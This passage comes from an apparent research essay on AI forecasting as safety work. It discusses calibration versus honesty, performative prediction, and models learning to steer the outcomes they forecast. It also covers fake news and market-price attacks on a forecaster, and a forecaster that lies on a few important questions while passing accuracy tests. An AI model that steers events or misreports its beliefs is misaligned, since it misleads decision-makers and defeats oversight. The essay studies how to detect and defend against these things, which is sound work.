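Zou and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on institutions. People want AI systems to give truthful, calibrated answers to questions that are too hard for people to answer themselves. Forecasting questions are a good test of this because they are hard for everyone when the model answers them but easy to check later. Exam questions are a poor test because people know the answers and the model may have memorised them. Open problems in philosophy have a different weakness, which is that people may be unable to recognise a better answer.

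This makes forecasting a good test of calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues list calibration as a safety problem because people who supervise an AI system need to know when to trust it and when to overrule it.

A model can be well calibrated without being honest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an honest model as one that asserts only what it believes. Suppose a model correctly believes that half of a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening and that the other half each have a 50% chance. If it says 70% for all of them, it is being dishonest, but 70% of the events will happen, so its calibration is perfect. To testers, it would look like an honest forecaster with less information.

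Training on the Brier score discourages this, because hiding the difference worsens the model's score by an average of 0.04 per question. But the training covers only questions that resolve. A model could learn to forecast honestly on those questions and still mislead people about events decades away, or about its own future behaviour.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest detecting dishonesty by looking for inconsistent answers, since a model that contradicts itself can't be asserting only what it believes. The consistency checks described earlier do this, but a contradiction may come from confusion rather than dishonesty, and a model that lies carefully would give consistent answers.

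Finnveden proposes a more direct test, in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can on questions that resolve within a year, and other people use its advice to make forecasts. If the forecasters don't notice the deception and forecast badly, developers should assume that a deceptive model could also mislead people about the long term. Researchers could use the same questions to learn which kinds of argument usually lead people to accurate forecasts, then rely on those kinds of argument for questions they can't check.

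### Safety or general capability

The main objection to counting forecasting as safety research is that it may simply make AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a more intelligent model could avoid some accidents but could also do more harm. They ask researchers to measure both how much a method advances a safety goal and how much it improves general abilities. A method clearly helps only if it improves safety more than general progress would have anyway.

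By this standard, they describe AI for better decision-making as a tentative research area, which would be less promising if it proved hard to pursue without advancing general capabilities. Zou and colleagues say that safety researchers should stop working on it in that case. In a checklist designed by Hendrycks and Mazeika, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their work supports research on general prediction, but they reply that forecasting may be a specialised skill, because at the extremes IQ hardly predicts how well people forecast world events.

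This reply is weak for AI, because models with better scores on general exams also tend to have better Brier scores, and much of the recent progress in forecasting came from better general models. But this evidence shows that general capability improves forecasting, while the objection is that work on forecasting improves general capability.

Evidence of that opposite effect is limited and varies by method. Combining several forecasts, or adjusting the final number with a formula, leaves the underlying model unchanged. Training OpenForecaster on news questions improved its calibration on unrelated exams, which helps safety. Training a model to find and weigh evidence, as *AlphaBet* did, seems more likely to improve general capabilities, because research and planning use the same skills.

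Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They consider accuracy a general capability and advise safety researchers to concentrate on the other two. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. In *Future-as-Label*, training improved a model's Brier score by 0.068 and reduced its calibration error from 22% to 10%. If the calibration error was about the same size across all its forecasts, better calibration accounts for roughly 0.22² − 0.10² = 0.038 of that improvement, so a little over half of the gain would clearly count as progress on safety.

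However, institutions often need better discrimination, which counts as a gain in capability under this test. The regulator's experts were already perfectly calibrated when they gave every model a 3% chance of causing an attack, so the $40 million benefit came entirely from better discrimination. Whether such a gain improves safety overall depends on who uses the forecasts and for what, which no benchmark score can measure.

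### What companies will build anyway

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika rated AI for better decision-making two out of three for importance, two for tractability and three for neglectedness, meaning that very few people were working on it. The neglectedness rating is now out of date, at least for accuracy on ordinary questions. xAI and Google DeepMind have entered ForecastBench, and several startups sell forecasts or trade on them. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A safety researcher who builds a slightly more accurate forecaster may therefore advance the field by only a few months.

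Finnveden anticipated this in 2024. He advised against projects that industry already has strong reasons to pursue or that more computing power will make unnecessary. He recommended generating and resolving forecasting questions automatically, finding reliable ways to date old text for backtests, and training models on data in chronological order. He also favoured benchmarks because they could give AI companies and governments early evidence of what such systems can do.

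Others have since made much progress on automatic question writing. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, argues that as AI automates research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools of this kind quickly, so building them will no longer be the hard part.

Trading rewards accurate forecasts only on questions that people want to bet on, such as sports results and cryptocurrency prices. Nobody can make much money by forecasting whether a proposed safety rule would prevent accidents. Safety funders can still reasonably support work on causal questions, questions nobody has asked, and tests of whether advice misleads people. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest that safety researchers can let others improve general capabilities and then apply those capabilities to safety problems.

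Finnveden also hopes to speed up AI's progress in understanding the world relative to its progress in building new technology. He counts forecasting, policy and strategy as understanding, and programming and biological engineering as building. Building usually gives quicker feedback and depends more on precise mathematical models, while understanding requires combining messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias. Different methods may therefore help with each. He suspects, but isn't confident, that faster progress in understanding would reduce accidents and misuse.

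### Rivals and attackers

For cybersecurity, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend clearly defensive work, such as detecting malicious programs, over work on breaking into computers. Forecasting can't be divided this way. A regulator can use a forecasting system to predict how a company would respond to a new rule, and the company can use the same system to predict how the regulator would respond to a violation.

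Finnveden proposes making these abilities widely available, and giving AI companies, governments and opposition parties access at about the same time so that they can check one another. This may keep one group from gaining a large advantage, but it would not stop attackers from using the same systems.

Better forecasts could make conflict between countries either less or more likely. If two governments both overestimate their chances of winning a war, accurate forecasts might lead them to negotiate. But an aggressor could also learn from an accurate forecast that an attack would succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise wars that start through misunderstanding, where the case for better forecasts is strongest.

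### Whether forecasts change decisions

US intelligence agencies provide the most thoroughly studied case. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on a prediction market open to staff across the intelligence community. The reports described likelihoods in words, so experienced analysts who had not traded on these questions translated the words into probabilities, and the market was more accurate than the translated forecasts.

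A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), pointed out several advantages of the market. Its participants had chosen to forecast, received clear feedback on their accuracy and could update their forecasts, while analysts often had to write reports quickly for policymakers and might get no chance to revise them.

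Even if the market was more accurate, the agencies made little use of it. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why intelligence reports did not systematically include such forecasts. Samotin and colleagues identified three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and lack of knowledge about the platforms. According to *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, both the US intelligence market and a similar one inside the UK government have since closed.

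The same essay says that if a document for a British minister contains a percentage, a senior official or the minister's private office is likely to send it back as too technical, and a minister who does see the number may not know what to do with it. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, a review by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites a second-hand account from the Covid-19 pandemic. In it, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, said that some of the most useful material he received was qualitative explanation rather than forecasts. The review also concludes that the best forecasters seem only slightly better than subject experts.

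Reports of success usually lack detail. FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey* credits Metaculus with helping US state governments make better decisions about Covid-19, but its introduction names no decision that changed. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes a pilot that avoided foreign policy and intelligence, and worked instead with ministries and agencies whose senior officials already supported forecasting. That was a sensible way to find uses for forecasts, but success there would be weak evidence that less willing officials would use them.

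Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, says its grantmakers often predict the results of their grants to test and improve their judgment. It closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Forecasting projects may now have to compete with other ways of achieving the same goals.

Some experienced forecasters want less funding for this work. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is by someone who ranked eighth on a forecasting platform and made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. The essay calls forecasting a solution in search of a problem and argues that people should start with a problem, then look for the best way to solve it. For the regulator's decision, this would mean first working out which probability would change the choice, then asking for a forecast of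 it.

Finnveden thinks AI forecasts may succeed where human ones did not. People are used to measuring AI numerically, so nobody has to persuade a profession to start recording its accuracy. If AI becomes much better than existing experts, institutions will also have strong reasons to use it. This would help overcome unfamiliarity, but ministers who have no interest in probabilities may be no more interested in those produced by AI. Finnveden also suggests adopting forecasting methods early, because people are more willing to support a method before they learn that it contradicts them.

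Because politicians are hard to persuade, Alexander proposes starting with funders and policy specialists in AI safety, many of whom already take forecasts seriously and could use them to choose grants and policies. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* gives a less hopeful view of this group, based on first-hand experience of organisations that champion forecasting but fail to use it for their own decisions.

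Some forecasting developers proposed in 2026 that AI systems should publish prominent forecasts on important questions about AI, with evidence and reasoning that anyone can check. Public forecasts could reach leaders who would never ask for them, partly through the chatbots those leaders already use. A reader could also reject one assumption and still learn from the rest of the reasoning. This fits the former Treasury adviser's experience that probabilities help most by exposing disagreements, as when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart. But clearer reasoning can't do much for leaders who don't want to know, and *AI for epistemics*, an essay on how AI could change what people believe, suggests that most of the task may be motivating people to seek accuracy.

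Governments and funders could test directly whether forecasts change decisions. Officials would write down what they planned to do for a series of real choices, receive a forecast for half of them, picked at random, and then record what they decided. If they changed their plans no more often when they received a forecast, better accuracy alone would be unlikely to help.

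## What can go wrong when people act on machine forecasts

A forecast that changes people's decisions can change the event it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts that an applicant may default. The lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

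### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose that announcing a probability *p* of a bank run makes the actual probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The forecast is accurate only if the two probabilities are equal. Solving *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p* gives *p* = 0.5, so 50% is the only accurate forecast.

With this chance of a run, the expected Brier score is

(0.1 + 0.8*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.9 − 0.8*p*)*p*² = 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*).

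| Announced forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Lower scores are better, so the only accurate forecast gets the worst score. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the true probability. Forecasts of 0% and 100% get the same score, although forecasting 0% leaves the bank fairly safe and forecasting 100% almost guarantees a run.

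Switching to another proper score does not solve the problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper score has cases like this, in which the only accurate forecast does not score best. But the incentive to mislead is small when the forecast has little influence on the outcome. If the chance of a run were 0.18 + 0.1*p*, where *p* is the forecast, the accurate forecast would be 20% and the best-scoring one about 16%. Forecasting 16% instead of 20% would improve the expected score by only 0.001.

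A system could learn to exploit this influence without anyone intending it. A developer who publishes forecasts from many versions of a system and keeps the versions with the best scores would end up with those that announced 0% or 100% for the bank. Repeatedly refitting a model to observed frequencies would instead bring a forecast of 90% down to 50%. When the model announces 90%, runs happen 82% of the time, so the refitted model announces 82%. Runs then happen about 76% of the time, and the next refit lowers the forecast again.

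Even accurate forecasts can determine what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if people acted on it. Repeatedly refitting the forecast would lead to 10% if it started below 60%, and to 90% if it started above. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so a forecaster could choose whether the bank probably survives without losing any accuracy.

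Other forecasts defeat themselves. In the previous section's example, a regulator delays an AI model's release if the chance of an attack is above 4%, and the delay cuts the chance from 8% to 4%. If the regulator follows a single published forecast of whether an attack will happen, no forecast can be accurate. A forecast above 4% causes a delay, which makes the true chance 4%, and a forecast of 4% or less leads to a release, which makes it 8%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want warnings of future risks to defeat themselves in this way. A useful warning may therefore make the forecaster's record look worse.

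### Evidence of steering in trained models

Researchers have produced steering in small artificial settings. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a program predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict at the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Steering often appeared when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best.

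They could prevent it by moving the copies between separate environments, so that no copy benefited later from its own influence. But this did not work well in their simulation of a news recommendation service.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) trained small models to predict the results of eight possible actions, using a method that took into account each prediction's effect on the user's choice. The models learned to push the user towards actions with predictable results. Their predictions became more accurate for the chosen actions and less accurate for the rest, and the user's results stopped improving.

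Steering remains a theoretical risk for language models that forecast real events, since none of these experiments tested one. Most of the language models described earlier learned from events that had already resolved, so their forecasts could not affect the outcomes. Hudson suggests that steering could still emerge if a model compares possible forecasts by their expected scores, or if a model trained on past events keeps optimizing its score once it can influence new ones. Competition between companies could also favour systems that make their own forecasts come true.

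### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small random share of forecasts from everyone and rewarding the system only for those. An automatic process later checks the hidden forecasts against the outcomes. Forecasts that people read do not affect the reward, so the system cannot increase it by influencing readers.

The drawback is that the system predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 companies whose profits depended partly on the published prediction. One company would have made a profit of 6 without a prediction, but made 7.8 after the system predicted 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The system's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

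This is less of a problem for warnings, because people often want to know what will happen if they do nothing. But the system learns only from hidden forecasts, so hiding few of them slows its training, while hiding many deprives people of advice. The method also fails if people ask another AI system the same question when a forecast is hidden. The first system may then take the second one's influence into account. This would be hard to prevent now that many companies offer AI forecasts.

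### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to ask for a conditional forecast for each action, such as releasing the AI model now or delaying it. This removes the circularity but gives the forecaster a new way to influence the choice.

Hudson illustrates this with two actions. The first has a 50% chance of a good result and the second has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the user to choose the first action and has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the user chooses the second instead, so the false forecast is never scored. The expected penalty falls to 0.56 because the second action's result is easier to predict.

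Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the others' average score from each one's score. Steering the user towards a more predictable action then helps all the forecasters equally. The remedy also depends on how the user chooses between actions, and one rule that works is to believe the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster gives a false forecast of 20% and the other an honest 50%, the user takes the first action, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is 0.22 lower than the honest one's.

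In Hudson's experiments, this kind of scoring prevented steering and reduced it in models that had already learned it. But the proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information, and the experiments used artificial data. Competition removes only the incentive to steer that comes from the score. Two forecasters that both had another incentive to promote the second action could still coordinate to mislead the user.

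Changing the scoring rule is less promising. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes/no questions, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can be designed to make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. However, such a rule must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical for training. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this much accuracy.

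### Over-reliance and risk-taking

In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people might rely too much on an accurate forecasting tool, and that a poorly presented forecast could encourage them to take risks. They cite research on risk compensation, people's tendency to be less careful when they feel protected. If a system's warnings prevent 60% of accidents but its users take three times as many risks, accidents rise by 20%, because 3 × 40% = 120%.

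In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Discussion with colleagues made forecasts more cautious and more accurate.

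The accuracy result is weak evidence because everyone forecast the price of the same share. If the price had risen sharply, the optimists might have done better. The increase in confidence is more worrying, but people may respond differently to a specialised forecasting system that shows its uncertainty and past record.

People who rely on a machine's forecasts can also lose what they would learn by forecasting themselves. Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. He also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Officials could keep some of this benefit by writing down their own forecasts before seeing the machine's.

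### When many institutions make the same mistake

Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of missing the signs of a crisis. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss the signs is about one in ten trillion. If they all follow the same model, it is 5%. The average number of banks that miss the signs is the same, but with a shared model they all miss them together, so none is prepared. Reliance on one model also gives its forecasts more influence over events, which strengthens any incentive to use them to steer events.

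People who use models from different companies may still get forecasts with similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula used for related questions in a tournament, the three models together count as only about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2, independent forecasters.

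This probably exaggerates how many mistakes they share. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation. Two perfect forecasters would always give the same probabilities, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. These were older models without access to news, and current systems that do their own research may differ more from one another.

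Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts showed no clear effect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

Adding more copies of one model does little to correct its errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which copies of a small Llama model traded on the answers to quiz questions. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were no better. The correlation between errors was about 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families.

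They trace much of the similarity to preference optimization, the stage of training that teaches a model which responses people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about common misconceptions, so the figures may not apply to questions about future events.

### Manipulating what a forecaster reads

If important decisions depend on a forecasting system, people will have reasons to manipulate the information it uses. *Advancing Event Forecasting* (2025), a position paper on forecasting with language models, lists malicious attacks among the main challenges. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks can't show how well a system resists these attacks, because few people have a reason to manipulate the information used to answer benchmark questions.

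Fake news would be especially effective against a system that treats repeated reports as independent evidence. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a report is twice as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't. Seeing the report should raise the forecast to 18%. If an attacker publishes it on five websites and the system counts each copy separately, the forecast rises to 78%.

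An attacker could also move a market price that the system uses. If the market price and the system's own forecast are both 30%, and the final forecast gives the market two-thirds of the weight, pushing the price to 60% moves the final forecast to 50%. Under the market rules in Begin and colleagues' simulations, the attacker would have to buy about $56 of contracts, with an expected loss of only $18 if 30% was right. Moving a busy real market would cost far more, and other traders could profit by correcting the price. But the attacker may only need the false price to last until the system reads it.

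Begin and colleagues also told some of their trading agents to bet against the truth. When eight out of ten agents did this, the market was right 59% of the time, compared with 70% for one honest agent working alone. When the agents debated the answers instead of trading, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

Developers could limit these attacks by tracing reports to their original source, averaging market prices over several days, and checking how much the forecast changes when the market price is left out. They could also add false articles to a stored news archive, such as the one in FutureSim, and measure how much the forecasts change.

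### A forecaster with aims of its own

A forecaster could also pass every accuracy test and still mislead people on a few important questions. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and lies on five, reporting a 2% chance for events that it correctly estimates at 20%. Its average expected Brier score worsens by only 0.00016, which is far too little for any of the tests described earlier to detect.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why training can't easily rule this out. Developers usually can't read a model's beliefs precisely, so they can reward only its behaviour. If they can reliably check every answer, a model earns the most reward by giving answers that match its beliefs. Without such checks, the reward may favour answers that merely convince the developers.

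Some evidence suggests that language models misreport their confidence when they have an incentive to. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), experimenters told a model its true chance of completing each task, and the model chose what confidence to report to a user. When its best strategy was always to claim high confidence, it did so about 72% of the time on tasks it was likely to fail. The experimenters had given the model an incentive to exaggerate, so this result doesn't show that forecasting systems have hidden aims.

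Scoring the important questions separately would make lies easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 20 independent events, when each actually has a 20% chance. There is a 79% chance that at least three will happen, compared with less than 1% if the forecasts were right. But testers would need to choose the questions in advance, and if the events are disasters, the evidence comes too late to prevent them.

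Other checks can be done before the outcome is known. An institution could give the same evidence to systems from several developers and investigate large disagreements. It should also have a separate system search for evidence, since a dishonest forecaster could mislead people by leaving out an important document. Testers could also ask the same question twice, once as a routine exercise and once as part of a major decision. If the forecast changes when the evidence hasn't, the forecaster may be responding to how people will use its answer.

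These checks could miss a forecaster that lies consistently, or several systems that share the same fault. Finnveden proposes a test in which one team deliberately builds a misleading adviser, which could show how often the checks work. Until the checks reliably catch such advisers, a good accuracy record is weak evidence that a forecaster will be honest when its answer could change an important decision.
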